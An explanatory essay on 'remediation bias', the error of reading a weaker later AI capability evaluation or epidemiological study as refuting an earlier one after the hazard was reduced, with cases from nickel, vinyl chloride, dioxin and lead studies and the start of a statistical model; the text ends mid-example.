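# Remediation bias in repeated capability evaluations: why later tests of an AI system can look weaker after developers act on earlier ones

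## What a repeated evaluation measures, and what remediation bias is

Remediation bias is the error of treating a weaker later result as evidence against an earlier one when somebody reduced the hazard in between. It can arise wherever people study a danger, act on what they learn and then study it again. For example, an employer might clean up a factory between two epidemiological studies of its workers, or a company might change an AI system between two safety tests.

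Suppose a team of testers gives a language model 50 hacking tasks in March, and the model completes 30. In response, the developer trains the model to refuse requests for working attacks and adds a filter that blocks many of the requests that still get through. In July, another team runs the same 50 tasks on the product, which has kept its name, and it completes 4. The July team tested a different system, which the developer had changed because of the March result. So the March result may have been entirely correct, even though a reader who sees both numbers would conclude that it was wrong.

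### From threat model to threshold

The March test was a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI system would help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modeling as an iterative process of identifying, analyzing and quantifying threats, usually with experts in the field. For hacking, the threat model might describe a criminal of modest skill who has to find a flaw in a widely used program, write code that exploits it, and move through the victim's network. The testers want to know which of those steps the criminal could not manage without the AI system.

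Next, testers need tasks. They can't have a model attack a real hospital, so they build stand-ins, such as a piece of code with a planted flaw and an instruction to find and exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes relative assessments, which use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), from bottleneck assessments, which focus on the capabilities experts consider most relevant, and threat simulations, which imitate a realistic scenario as far as safety allows. All three assume that the stand-in is a good proxy for the real thing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out how much the conclusions depend on that assumption. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but it could do better or worse on the problems real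 attackers face.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They improve the prompts, supply tools, allow repeated attempts, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In a framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools, and gives overcoming the model's refusals as one reason to use them. The graders gave the framework only half marks for justifying its elicitation, partly because the developer had not tied these methods to the effort a real attacker would make.

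Elicitation can affect a score more than all other factors combined. Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (errors that let a program write outside its allotted memory) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several.

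The result is a score, often just the share of tasks completed. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper ones.

Developers compare the score with a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes as a predefined notion of risk that indicates when further action is warranted. For hacking, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that action may be further assessment, stronger safeguards, or both. Thresholds exist so that a high score will cause a change. If they work as intended, anyone who repeats the test after the most alarming results will be testing a different system.

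### Which system the score describes

"The model can hack" may mean several things, and a change by the developer can make some of them false while leaving others true.

Capability is what a system can do when it is well prompted, equipped and motivated. Propensity is how often it does something under given conditions. A locksmith who never burgles houses is capable of burglary but has no propensity for it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (exercising it successfully). Testers observe only performance. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, just as it would if it were unable to do the task, so the model could have been as capable of hacking in July as it was in March despite the fall from 30 to 4.

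There is some evidence that capability and propensity can vary separately in practice. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do with dangerous tools when under pressure. It found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe behavior, and that more capable models were not inherently safer. But propensity can also affect how well a system performs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) studied four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about), and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because their propensities differed. Propensity therefore affects the score even when nobody set out to measure it. Testers who want to measure capability alone have to work to exclude propensity, for instance by testing a version of the system without safety training.

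A model also differs from the service built around it. The model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers. The service that customers use includes the model, its standing instructions, its tools, the filters on what goes in and comes out, and the rules about who may have an account. In the invented case, refusal training altered the model, while the filter altered only the service. Somebody who stole the file would get the refusal training but not the filter. A team can therefore find a service hard to misuse without contradicting another team that found the underlying model capable. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, separates these two kinds of test by leaving safeguard testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, outside the scope of its guidance on automated evaluations.

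A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, which testers can test again unchanged. A product name usually covers a succession of snapshots, and the developer can also change the filters or standing instructions without changing the name. Two tests under the same name may therefore not measure the same system. Researchers outside AI safety face the same difficulty. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying chatbots as an influence on health, and sketches a study that would follow adolescents for 12 months to see whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression. It lists changes to the chatbot between measurements as one of the difficulties. Daily use of the same chatbot may not be the same exposure in December as in January.

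### Three ways to repeat a test

Someone who wants to check the March result might rerun the same test on the same snapshot, run a new test on the same snapshot, or test a later version. People call all three "replication", but a low score means something different in each case.

Rerunning the same test on the same snapshot checks how stable the score is. The score will vary a little even though nothing has changed. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) attributes this to the finite sample of tasks and to models' sensitivity to small perturbations, to context and to the strategy they use when answering. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, independently, the standard deviation of its total is about 3.5 tasks. A drop from 30 to 26 on a rerun is therefore unremarkable, while a drop to 4 would mean that something is wrong with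 one of the two runs.

A true rerun is hard to do because the second team needs the exact prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it noted that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. Some supposed reruns are probably new tests.

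A new test on the same snapshot uses different tasks, or the same tasks with different elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% when a later team ran a repeat of this sort. If the July team had given the March snapshot 50 new hacking tasks and it had completed 4, the two results would be in real disagreement. The March tasks might have been unusually easy, the model might have seen their solutions in training, or the July team might have elicited badly. In any of these cases, provided that the March team scored properly, the model did complete those 30 tasks, and the new test would only cast doubt on how far that success extends.

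The July team tested a later version of the system. Even if it had copied the March team's tasks, prompts and scoring exactly, it would have measured how the changed system performs, so the July result would not be a check on the March result. The changed system's performance is still worth measuring, and the July result may be more useful to a customer or a regulator than the March one.

### The four parts of remediation bias

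Remediation bias has four necessary conditions: a first evaluation finds a hazard; developers reduce the hazard because of that result; a second evaluation measures the changed system; and someone treats the second result as evidence against the first while ignoring the change.

Suppose that no one tested the model in March, and that the developer added the refusal training and the filter as a routine precaution. The July team finds 4 of 50. A reader might still wrongly conclude, for example, that the underlying model cannot hack, but there is no earlier finding that the July score could lead them to doubt.

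If the developer had instead taken no action on the March result, but in May had replaced the model with a smaller one under the same name to save money, the July score would again be low and the comparison would again be a bad one. The cause, however, would be ordinary version change. The distinction matters because ordinary changes can push a score up or down, whereas remediation is aimed at whatever the first test found. As a result, the more seriously a developer takes a finding, the more the later result will seem to contradict it.

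Suppose next that the developer does respond, with the same training and the same filter, but the July team tests the archived March snapshot instead of the updated system. The remediation has not changed the snapshot, so a low score now bears directly on the March result, and the reader is right to ask which team made a mistake.

Finally, the events could be the same but the reader could conclude that the model was able to do this in March, and that users now get much less help because the developer acted. Both scores remain valid, and the reader makes no error. The fault therefore lies in the inference rather than in either test. This raises the question of whether "bias" is quite the right word, which is discussed later with numbers.

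The March team may still have scored carelessly or chosen silly tasks. The July result cannot show whether it did, because a sound March test and a sloppy one could both have led to the same fix and the same low score afterwards.

### The status of the name

"Remediation bias" does not appear to be an established term and is best taken as a description. Three of epidemiologists' catalogs of bias seem to have no entry for it. Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979) contains an early catalog, with 56 entries by the count in the Catalogue of Bias' *A word about evidence*. Delgado-Rodríguez and Llorca (2004) list 69. The online Catalogue of Bias, which a group of researchers began in 2017 to build on Sackett's work, is still growing.

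Some existing entries are close to remediation bias. Sackett's "non-contemporaneous control bias" covers comparisons that fail because definitions, exposures, diseases or treatments changed over time, and the Catalogue's "chronological bias" arises when participants who join a study early face different exposures or risks from those who join later. Neither requires that an earlier finding caused the change. In "previous opinion bias", also in Sackett's list, an earlier result does influence a later one, but through the diagnostic process, because doctors who know the first diagnosis may examine the patient differently.

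An example that Sackett gives under "prevalence-incidence bias" is probably the closest to remediation bias in mechanism. Researchers in the Framingham heart study measured men's cholesterol and then followed them. The odds of developing coronary disease were 2.40 times as high in the top quarter for cholesterol as in the rest. When the researchers instead compared men with and without the disease at a later examination, using cholesterol readings from that examination, the odds ratio was only 1.16. They suggested that the patients had become more careful about their diet after falling ill, which would have changed the exposure and weakened the measured link. The trigger here was a diagnosis, though, rather than a published study.

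Epidemiologists mostly discuss the problem under two other headings, exposure contrast and study sensitivity. Exposure contrast is the gap in exposure between the more and less exposed people in a study. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, use study sensitivity to mean whether a study has a wide enough range of exposure and a long enough follow-up to observe a true effect. They add that seemingly inconsistent results may reflect real differences in exposure, and may then strengthen confidence in the studies as a group. Cooper, Lunn and colleagues (2016), in *Study sensitivity*, had already suggested that reviewers might assess sensitivity separately from the risk of bias, since a carefully run study of workers in a factory that has already cut its emissions can still have little effect to detect. *COSMOS-E*,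 a guide to reviewing observational studies of the causes of disease, has reviewers check whether any negative study had enough people exposed, at high enough levels and for long enough, to show an effect.

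## How hazard studies weaken after exposure is reduced

A team that studies a factory after its owners have cleaned it up will usually find less disease than a team that studied it before. The size of the difference depends on whom the researchers count, how long they wait and which measure they choose.

Exposure is contact with a suspected cause of disease, such as the dust a furnace worker breathes. A cohort is a group of people researchers follow over time to see who falls ill. The relative risk is the disease rate in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people. If lung cancer kills 30 of every 1,000 exposed workers and 10 of every 1,000 similar unexposed workers, the relative risk is 3, and the exposed group has 20 excess deaths per 1,000.

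Where nobody in the factory is clearly unexposed, researchers often compare the workers with the general population. They multiply the workers' total years under observation by the national death rates for people of the same age and sex in the same period to get the number of deaths expected if the job had no effect. The observed-to-expected ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by this number. Latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of disease, is often decades for cancer, so this year's cancer deaths mostly reflect working conditions from long ago.

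### The Welsh nickel refinery

Doll, Morgan and Speizer (1970), in *Cancers of the Lung and Nasal Sinuses in Nickel Workers*, followed 845 men from a nickel refinery in South Wales. Earlier work had suggested that the refinery once caused cancer but had stopped doing so by 1925. But its refining process still involved nickel carbonyl, which had since produced tumors in rats, so Doll and colleagues wanted better evidence that the danger had gone. They grouped the men by the year they started work and counted deaths between 1939 and 1966.

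| Men who started work | Number of men | Lung cancer deaths (expected) | Ratio | Nasal cancer deaths (expected) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1925 | 563 | 105 (13.94) | 7.5 | 39 (0.107) | 364 |
| 1925 to 1944 | 282 | 8 (about 6.2) | 1.3 | 0 (0.036) | 0 |
| Both groups pooled | 845 | 113 (about 20.1) | 5.6 | 39 (0.143) | 273 |

Anyone who had studied only the later men would have found no nasal cancer and 8 lung cancer deaths, against about 6 expected from national rates, a difference well within chance. They could reasonably have concluded that working at this refinery did not cause cancer. That would have been roughly true under the conditions the later men worked in, but badly wrong under those their older colleagues had faced.

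The small number of later men does not explain the weaker result either. If the old ratios had still applied, about 47 of these 282 men would have died of lung cancer and about 13 of nasal cancer. The result is therefore good evidence that the hazard had shrunk a great deal. It is weaker evidence that the hazard had disappeared, since 8 deaths against 6.2 expected are compatible with a true ratio from about 0.6 to 2.5.

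Pooling the two groups gives a lung cancer ratio of about 5.6, which is too low for the men who breathed the old dust and far too high for the men who didn't. The pooled ratio also depends on how many men are in each group, so adding another thousand recent recruits would have lowered it further without changing anybody's risk.

The later men were apparently not much healthier than the earlier ones, apart from the cancers that the refinery had caused. Doll and colleagues found that deaths from causes other than cancer were about 20% above the national rate in both groups, which was normal for that part of Wales.

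Between 1920 and 1925 the refinery introduced less dusty calciners (furnaces for roasting the ore), some protection against dust, and arsenic-free acid. Nobody suspected a cancer hazard until 1927, and Bradford Hill did not establish one until 1939, in a report to the company. The case therefore shows how lower exposure affects a result, but the changes do not count as remediation because the company was not responding to a study.

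The improvement would also have been hard to see for anyone who grouped the deaths by date instead of by when the men started work. Among those who had worked there before 1925, the risk of nasal cancer stayed about the same for 15 to 42 years after the carcinogen had gone. Seven of them developed it in 1939–41, and five in 1962–66. Their lung cancer risk did decline, although Doll and colleagues thought this might be because the heavy smokers had died first.

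### Vinyl chloride after 1974

The cancer risk from vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, was found before exposure was reduced. Rats exposed to it had developed tumors by about 1970, but it was unclear what this meant for humans. In January 1974, American doctors reported angiosarcoma of the liver in vinyl chloride workers. To Duck, who worked for the oil company BP and wrote *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (1975), the cause seemed obvious from the outset because the cancer is so rare and matched the animal results so exactly. Duck describes a "complete reappraisal of safety standards" as one result.

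From April 1975, the US workplace regulator required plants to cut average exposure from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm, and virtually all of them did so in under two years (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005, *Vinyl Chloride*). Sass and colleagues, who are sharply critical of the industry, add that manufacturers had heard in late 1972 about tumors in animals at 250 ppm, half of what the law then allowed for workers. Exposure could therefore have been cut sooner, but the cut came in response to the public finding.

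Exposure can be measured in ppm-years, the average level multiplied by the years spent at it. The review *Micro- and Nanoplastics as Disruptors of Digestive and Hepatopancreatic Homeostasis* (2026) describes a study of 9,951 men who had worked at 35 American plants between 1942 and 1972. Their risks of angiosarcoma and of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, rose only above 1,000 ppm-years. A man could reach that dose in two years at the old limit, but would need a thousand years at the new one. Researchers studying men who started work in 1980 would therefore be very unlikely to find the liver cancers that led to the new limit, however well they did their job.

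The result weakened over time in one group of European workers. Gennaro, Ceppi and colleagues (2008), in *Reanalysis of updated mortality among vinyl and polyvinyl chloride workers*, studied 1,658 men who had worked between 1950 and 1985 at a petrochemical plant in Porto Marghera, near Venice. They compared the blue-collar workers with the plant's technicians and clerks, who had little or no exposure. The blue-collar workers' relative risk of death from any cause was 2.09 for 1972 to 1995 and 0.97 for 1995 to 1999.

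Gennaro and colleagues suggest that the exposure, or its effect, had been greater in the past, although the second figure alone would make the work look harmless. Their explanation fits with *Mortality for Lung Cancer among PVC Baggers* (Girardi, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), which reports that exposure to vinyl chloride in the United States and Europe peaked in the 1950s and lasted until the 1970s. However, neither paper traces what the Porto Marghera plant did in response to the news of 1974. The 0.97 is also uncertain because it is based on 69 deaths among blue-collar workers and only some of the 19 deaths among technicians and clerks over the whole 28 years.

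Meanwhile, the estimated number of tumor deaths due to the work went up, from 28.1 to 34.9. Gennaro and colleagues calculated such numbers by multiplying the deaths among exposed workers by (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. This is the share of deaths that would not have happened at the unexposed workers' rate. For tumors over the full period, the relative risk was 1.42 and there were 118 deaths, so the estimate is 118 × 0.42/1.42, or 34.9. For all causes of death together, the estimate hardly moved, from 83.2 to 81.3. (A total of past deaths can't really shrink. The late, weak years had lowered the single ratio that the formula applies to every death, including the early ones.)

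Latency explains the rise in tumor deaths. In the American cohort, the median latency was 36 years for angiosarcoma and 48 for hepatocellular carcinoma. For a man who started work in 1960, those intervals end in 1996 and 2008. Some of the men who died of tumors at Porto Marghera in the late 1990s were probably dying from exposure in the 1950s and 1960s, even though the plant's effect on overall mortality could no longer be seen. The figure of 34.9 is uncertain, because the interval around the relative risk of 1.42 runs from 0.79 to 2.57, which includes no effect.

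The excess risk of other cancers seems to fade much faster. Men who bagged PVC powder at the plant had an excess of lung cancer. Gennaro and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the men's observed-to-expected ratio fell from 2.4 five years after they left the job to below 1 after 15 to 20 years. Lung cancer risk declines similarly in smokers who quit. But when Girardi and colleagues extended the follow-up to 2017 and adjusted for smoking, men who had only ever worked as baggers still had about twice the lung cancer mortality of men who had never done the job. They note that studies have found this excess more often in older, heavily exposed plants than in recent cohorts, and they attribute the difference to the fall in exposure.

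The later, weaker results seem to have led few people to doubt the 1974 finding about angiosarcoma, probably because the original evidence was so strong. The argument has been over other cancers, for which the first evidence was weaker. Sass and colleagues describe two industry-sponsored studies of brain cancer in American workers. The observed-to-expected ratio was 1.80 in the 1991 study and 1.42 in the 2000 study, so the later study's researchers wrote that the risk had "attenuated". But among the men with the longest work histories, the ratio in 2000 was 1.77. The average for a whole cohort can fall while the ratio among its most exposed men is about as high as the cohort's earlier average. It is still unclear whether vinyl chloride causes brain cancer, and a drop from 1.80 to 1.42 does little to settle the question.

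### The Dutch dioxin factory

A harder case comes from a Dutch herbicide factory where some workers were exposed to TCDD, a dioxin. *TCDD and cancer* (Boffetta, Mundt and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of two follow-ups. By 1991, 51 of the 549 exposed workers and 7 of the 482 unexposed workers had died of cancer, a relative risk of 4.1. By 2006, total cancer deaths had reached 81 and 31, and the relative risk was 1.31. For lung cancer, the relative risk fell from 6.5 to 1.15.

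The first result may have been wrong. It depended on a comparison group with 7 cancer deaths, only one of them from lung cancer. Chance strongly affects a count that low, and 7 deaths are compatible with a true average of about 3 to 14. If unusually few unexposed workers had died of cancer by chance up to 1991, the first ratio would have been too high and would have fallen as more of them died, as inflated first results tend to do.

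Alternatively, the first result may have been right, and the excess may have shrunk because the exposure had ended. The additional years of follow-up were increasingly far from the period when the workers took in most of their dioxin, so they would have diluted a real excess, much as at Porto Marghera. Between the two follow-ups, another 30 exposed workers and 24 unexposed workers died of cancer. Based on the original group sizes, the exposed workers' cancer death rate was only about 1.1 times that of the unexposed workers, without adjusting for age or for workers who had already died.

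Both accounts predict that ratio. The deaths in the comparison group are more revealing, because ending one group's exposure cannot raise another group's death rate. The unexposed workers had 7 cancer deaths in the first 37 years and 24 in the next 15, roughly an eightfold rise in deaths per year. If the early period had unusually few deaths by chance, that would help explain the rise, but so would aging, since cancer death rates climb steeply between the forties and the sixties. Aging would also have increased deaths among the exposed workers, but a shrinking excess of deaths from the exposure could have hidden that increase.

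Some further evidence weighs against a large effect. In an analysis by estimated TCDD exposure, risk did not tend to rise with dose, and 140 workers employed during an accident that released a lot of TCDD had a relative risk of 1.56, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.80. Researchers could also still measure dioxin in workers' blood years after they left the job, so their exposure may have continued after they left. Boffetta and colleagues call the reason for the difference between the two reports "unclear", which seems right.

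Whether TCDD causes cancer in people doesn't depend on the results from this factory. Boffetta and colleagues concluded that the recent human evidence fell far short of demonstrating that it does. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies carcinogens for the World Health Organization, had judged the human evidence sufficient in 2009, based on all cancers combined. Turner, Straif and colleagues (2024) report the same classification in *Five decades of occupational cancer epidemiology*. They also ask for continued follow-up of old cohorts and better estimates of exposure, which are needed to choose between the two accounts of the Dutch result.

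### Which measures fall with exposure

Some measures of a hazard, such as the number of excess cases, depend on how much of it people are exposed to, so they fall when exposure falls. If a company cuts dust by 90%, fewer workers will eventually get the disease it causes, even though each gram of dust is as dangerous as before.

Ratios that compare people who were ever exposed with people who never were will usually fall too, because "ever exposed" combines very different doses. Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, give the example of a steel mill where men who had ever worked in the coke plant had 1.7 times the expected deaths from lung cancer. Nearly all of the excess came from a small group who worked on top of the ovens. Men who had worked there for at least five years had 10 times the expected deaths. If the mill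 then enclosed its ovens and went on hiring, every new man would enter the "ever worked" category with a small dose, and the ratio of 1.7 would fall towards 1, even though the risk to the men with long exposure had been just as high as first measured.

A cleanup can also make researchers' exposure labels less accurate. The label "furnace worker" may be a good guide to who breathed the dust before the cleanup, but a poor one afterwards. Blair and colleagues calculate how much mislabeling reduces the apparent risk. Suppose a fifth of workers meet a hazard that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%, and the researchers correctly label 80% of the exposed and 80% of the unexposed. Half of the people they label "exposed" will then be unexposed, because unexposed workers outnumber exposed workers four to one. The apparent increase in risk drops from 50% to about 20%, which many studies would be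 unable to distinguish from chance.

The risk per unit of dose need not fall. Mastrangelo, Fedeli and colleagues (2004), in *Increased Risk of Hepatocellular Carcinoma and Liver Cirrhosis in Vinyl Chloride Workers*, estimated this risk for the Porto Marghera cohort. They calculated each man's cumulative exposure by multiplying the typical vinyl chloride level in each of his jobs by the years he spent there and adding the results. They compared 13 men who had hepatocellular carcinoma with 139 who had no cancer or chronic liver disease. With alcohol and hepatitis infection held constant, each additional 1,000 ppm-years multiplied the odds of the cancer by 1.71.

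By that estimate, a man who works for ten years at 500 ppm accumulates 5,000 ppm-years, and his odds go up by a factor of 1.71 to the fifth power, or about 14.6. A man who works for ten years at 1 ppm accumulates 10 ppm-years, and his odds go up by about half of one percent. A study of men like the first would find a large effect and a study of men like the second would find nothing, even though the effect of vinyl chloride per ppm-year is the same in both.

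The calculation extrapolates further than 13 cases can support. The interval around the 1.71 runs from 1.28 to 2.44, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds down to 10 ppm-years. Risk per unit of dose can also depend on other risk factors. Mastrangelo and colleagues found that heavy drinking and high exposure together were far more dangerous than either alone, so an estimate from a region of heavy drinkers may be too high for other places. The evidence therefore supports no claim stronger than "need not fall".

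Researchers also need people with different doses to estimate risk per unit of dose. If everyone in a new cohort has between 5 and 10 ppm-years, exposure varies too little for the study to distinguish the old estimate from zero, so the study has low sensitivity. One way to interpret a weak later result is to check whether it rules out the effect that the earlier study would predict at the later dose. At the nickel refinery, deaths among the later men do rule out the old ratios, so something must have changed. A cohort exposed to 1 ppm of vinyl chloride could not rule out Mastrangelo and colleagues' estimate even if it included every PVC worker in the world.

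Soskolne, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Toolkit for detecting misused epidemiological methods*, list many of the same weaknesses as techniques for manufacturing doubt. One is to stop the follow-up too early, when asbestos cancers, for example, can take 45 years to appear. Another is to accumulate a large number of person-years from young workers with short exposures, and a third is to average heavily exposed people with lightly exposed ones. Somebody who wanted a reassuring answer could choose such a study on purpose. But an honest study of a cleaned-up plant with a young workforce can have all of these features too, so the design alone won't show whether a study was meant to mislead.

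A hazard study can also produce a weak result because of the comparison group it uses. Earlier analyses of the Porto Marghera cohort compared the whole workforce with the general population of the region and found fewer deaths than expected. Gennaro and colleagues attributed this largely to the healthy worker effect, in which people fit enough to hold a factory job tend to outlive the general population, which includes people too ill to work. So if the first study of a plant uses the plant's own clerks for comparison and the second uses national rates, the result can weaken even though exposure hasn't changed.

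### Recording the cleanup in Omaha

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by recording who received the remediation and when. Omaha, Nebraska, had a lead smelter for more than a century, and screening found that children in the east of the city had more lead in their blood than the national average. The city then asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to look for the source, according to the EPA's history of the site. The screening results led the agency to reduce the hazard by digging up and replacing contaminated soil between 1999 and 2016.

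*Estimating the Effects of Soil Remediation on Children's Blood Lead*, a study by EPA scientists and others, matched children's blood tests with the amount of lead in the soil where they lived. For each test, the researchers also recorded whether the EPA had already cleaned the property where the child was living. Before remediation, children whose own yards had between 400 and 800 ppm of lead had twice the odds of a high blood lead level compared with children whose yards had 200 ppm or less. After remediation, the lead level of the child's own yard no longer predicted the result, but the level in the surrounding neighborhood still did.

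If two teams unaware of the cleanup had run separate studies, one before it and one after, the first would have reported that lead in a family's yard doubles the odds of a high blood lead level, and the second would have reported no association. The second study would look like a failure to replicate the first. A record of the remediation would explain the difference, because lead in the yard mattered until someone replaced the soil. The persistent effect of the neighborhood also suggests that children spend time away from home and that dust spreads between yards.

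Recording the cleanup doesn't by itself show how much it helped. Blood lead had been falling across the United States since the late 1970s, partly because of the end of leaded gasoline, and EPA's *Reducing Children's Lead Exposure in Omaha, Nebraska* (2018) acknowledges that many factors may have contributed to the drop in Omaha. Overall, the odds of a high reading were 1.52 times as high before remediation as after. When the researchers tried to separate the cleanup's effect from the general trend, the ratio was 1.18 (interval 1.02 to 1.37). They advise caution even about this estimate, because the remediation dates did not line up well between the homes they compared.

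Remediated yards can also still be contaminated. In 2026, ProPublica and a local partner, the Flatwater Free Press, reported on their own tests of more than 600 Omaha properties, including 150 that the EPA said it had cleaned. About 1 in 10 of the cleaned yards still had more lead than the 400 ppm that was supposed to trigger a cleanup. The EPA had replaced only the sections of a yard that averaged above the limit, and dust from nearby untreated yards or old paint may have recontaminated some yards. Remediation status shows only that a cleanup was done, so researchers have to measure the soil again to know what a child is exposed to.

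At Bunker Hill in Idaho, another former smelter site, remediation was tied even more closely to measurement. *Estimating Children's Soil/Dust Ingestion Rates through Retrospective Analyses of Blood Lead Biomonitoring* describes how officials used each year's blood survey to decide where to replace soil next. They gave priority to the homes of children with high readings, of pregnant women, and of all children up to the age of six. This was a sensible way to protect children, but it made it harder to learn about lead, because the homes that contributed most to one year's finding were the most likely to have changed by the next. Some children with high readings would also have had lower ones the following year without any new soil, through regression to the mean.

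### Findings that make later results stronger

People who hear about a finding can also change their behavior in a way that strengthens later results. *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors* (Oster, 2019) shows this with vitamin E. Sales rose after two prominent papers reported in 1993 that people who took vitamin E had less heart disease. Sales fell after a 2004 review of randomized trials suggested that the supplements did no good and might even increase mortality.

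Oster used data from the Nurses' Health Study, which has surveyed a cohort of about 120,000 American nurses every two years since 1976. Before 1993, nurses who took vitamin E were 10% less likely to die in the two years after a survey than nurses who did not. Between 1993 and 2004 they were 25% less likely to die. After 2004 the difference was back to around 10%. The effect of the vitamin itself presumably did not change over these periods.

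The kind of people who took vitamin E had changed. In a national survey, people who took it were 0.7 percentage points less likely to smoke than others before 1993, 4 points less likely while the vitamin was in favor, and 1.6 points less likely afterwards. The gaps in education, income, exercise and diet also widened in the middle period. People who follow new health advice tend to be those who were already looking after themselves, and their good health makes the advice look better than it is. Adjusting for smoking, existing illness and other measured factors left the pattern almost unchanged, so the groups must also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

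This explanation assumes that vitamin E has the same effect on everyone. If the people who started taking it after 1993 benefited more than earlier users, the association would have strengthened for a legitimate reason. Oster considers this less likely but cannot rule it out.

Warnings can have the same effect as recommendations. In the earliest data that Oster examined, people who ate more sugar were no heavier than others. By the latest period, after years of advice against sugar, they were considerably heavier. If health-conscious people are the first to give something up, the people who continue will increasingly have other risks, and a later study may exaggerate the harm. The effect on later results therefore depends on how exposure is reduced. Enclosing a factory furnace lowers everyone's exposure, whatever their habits, which tends to weaken later results. A newspaper warning can weaken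 or strengthen them, because exposure drops mostly among people who heed warnings.

### The dispute over false positives

Epidemiologists disagree about how suspicious to be of an alarming result. In 2008 Boffetta, who also led the dioxin review, published *False-positive results in cancer epidemiology* with McLaughlin and four others. It argued that "epidemiology is particularly prone to the generation of false-positive results", a line Blair and colleagues quote in their reply. Boffetta's group pointed to studies that test many hypotheses at once or pick out striking subgroups after seeing the data. They argued that confounding, where a third factor produces the association, could account for relative risks as high as 1.5 to 2. They also thought small negative studies often go unpublished, citing research on dioxin and non-Hodgkin lymphoma as an example.

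In their view, researchers then made things worse by overinterpreting new findings and playing down inconsistencies, and governments might adopt costly and possibly harmful measures as a result. They wanted researchers to decide how to report their results before seeing them, and everyone else to be more skeptical of observational findings.

Blair and colleagues replied that this case rested on a handful of examples. They argued that most of the processes Boffetta's group described could produce false negatives as easily as false positives, and that the most common error, accidentally mislabeling who was exposed, usually makes a real effect look smaller. They accepted that confounding was possible but said that smoking, for instance, had rarely explained occupational lung cancers. In response to the charge of hype, they compared the papers that Boffetta's group had criticized with papers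 by members of that group and found no difference in the language.

Blair and colleagues were also more worried about the consequences of a false negative than those of a false positive. A new positive finding attracts other researchers, who soon discover whether they can confirm it, as happened when one study linked coffee to pancreatic cancer and several others failed to find the link. A false negative may not prompt anyone to look again, and people can go on dying of the hazard. On the concern that governments might act hastily, Blair and colleagues said that IARC had never, to their knowledge, classified something as a human carcinogen on the basis of a single study.

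In a later exchange of letters, Boffetta's group wrote that expert committees' conclusions are consensus documents and that nobody should mistake them for science, which is always provisional. Blair and colleagues agreed that science is provisional, but replied that people making decisions can only use the evidence they have at the time.

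## A model of the effect, with worked numbers

An alarming result can shrink when it is repeated, either because chance inflated it the first time or because somebody has since reduced the hazard. At the Dutch dioxin factory, both explanations fitted the later deaths about equally well. A simple model includes both effects and gives the size of each.

### Splitting the fall into parts

A system's level on a test is the average score it would get if testers could run the test on it over and over. A single run gives the level plus noise, which is the luck of that run and averages zero. Write L(system, test) for the level. Then:

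first score = L(old system, old test) + first noise

second score = L(new system, new test) + second noise

The fall is the first score minus the second. Adding and subtracting the level of the new system on the old test splits it up:

fall = [L(old system, old test) − L(new system, old test)] + [L(new system, old test) − L(new system, new test)] + first noise − second noise

The bracket that compares the old system with the new one is the remediation effect, if the developer changed nothing else. The bracket that compares the old test with the new one covers any difference in tasks, scoring or elicitation, and it is zero if the second team copies the first team's test exactly. Testers can estimate the two brackets separately if they also run the new system on the old test.

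For systems picked at random, both noise terms average zero and drop out. But a developer who remediates only when the first score passes a threshold has not picked at random. A system just below the threshold gets flagged if it has a lucky run, and a system just above it escapes if it has an unlucky one. So the flagged systems had, on average, better luck than the rest. Their second run has no connection with the selection, and its noise averages zero as usual. Hence, among flagged systems:

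expected fall = remediation effect + change in the test + average first noise

The last term is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. *Regression to the mean* (2004) describes how it can make natural variation in repeated data look like real change. The effect would appear even if the developer did nothing.

### A thousand systems

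Suppose 1,000 AI systems take the same test. Their true levels follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 40 points out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The noise in their scores is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5, which is about right for a test of 100 independent tasks. The developers remediate every system that scores above 50, and remediation removes 20 points. Then a second team runs an identical test.

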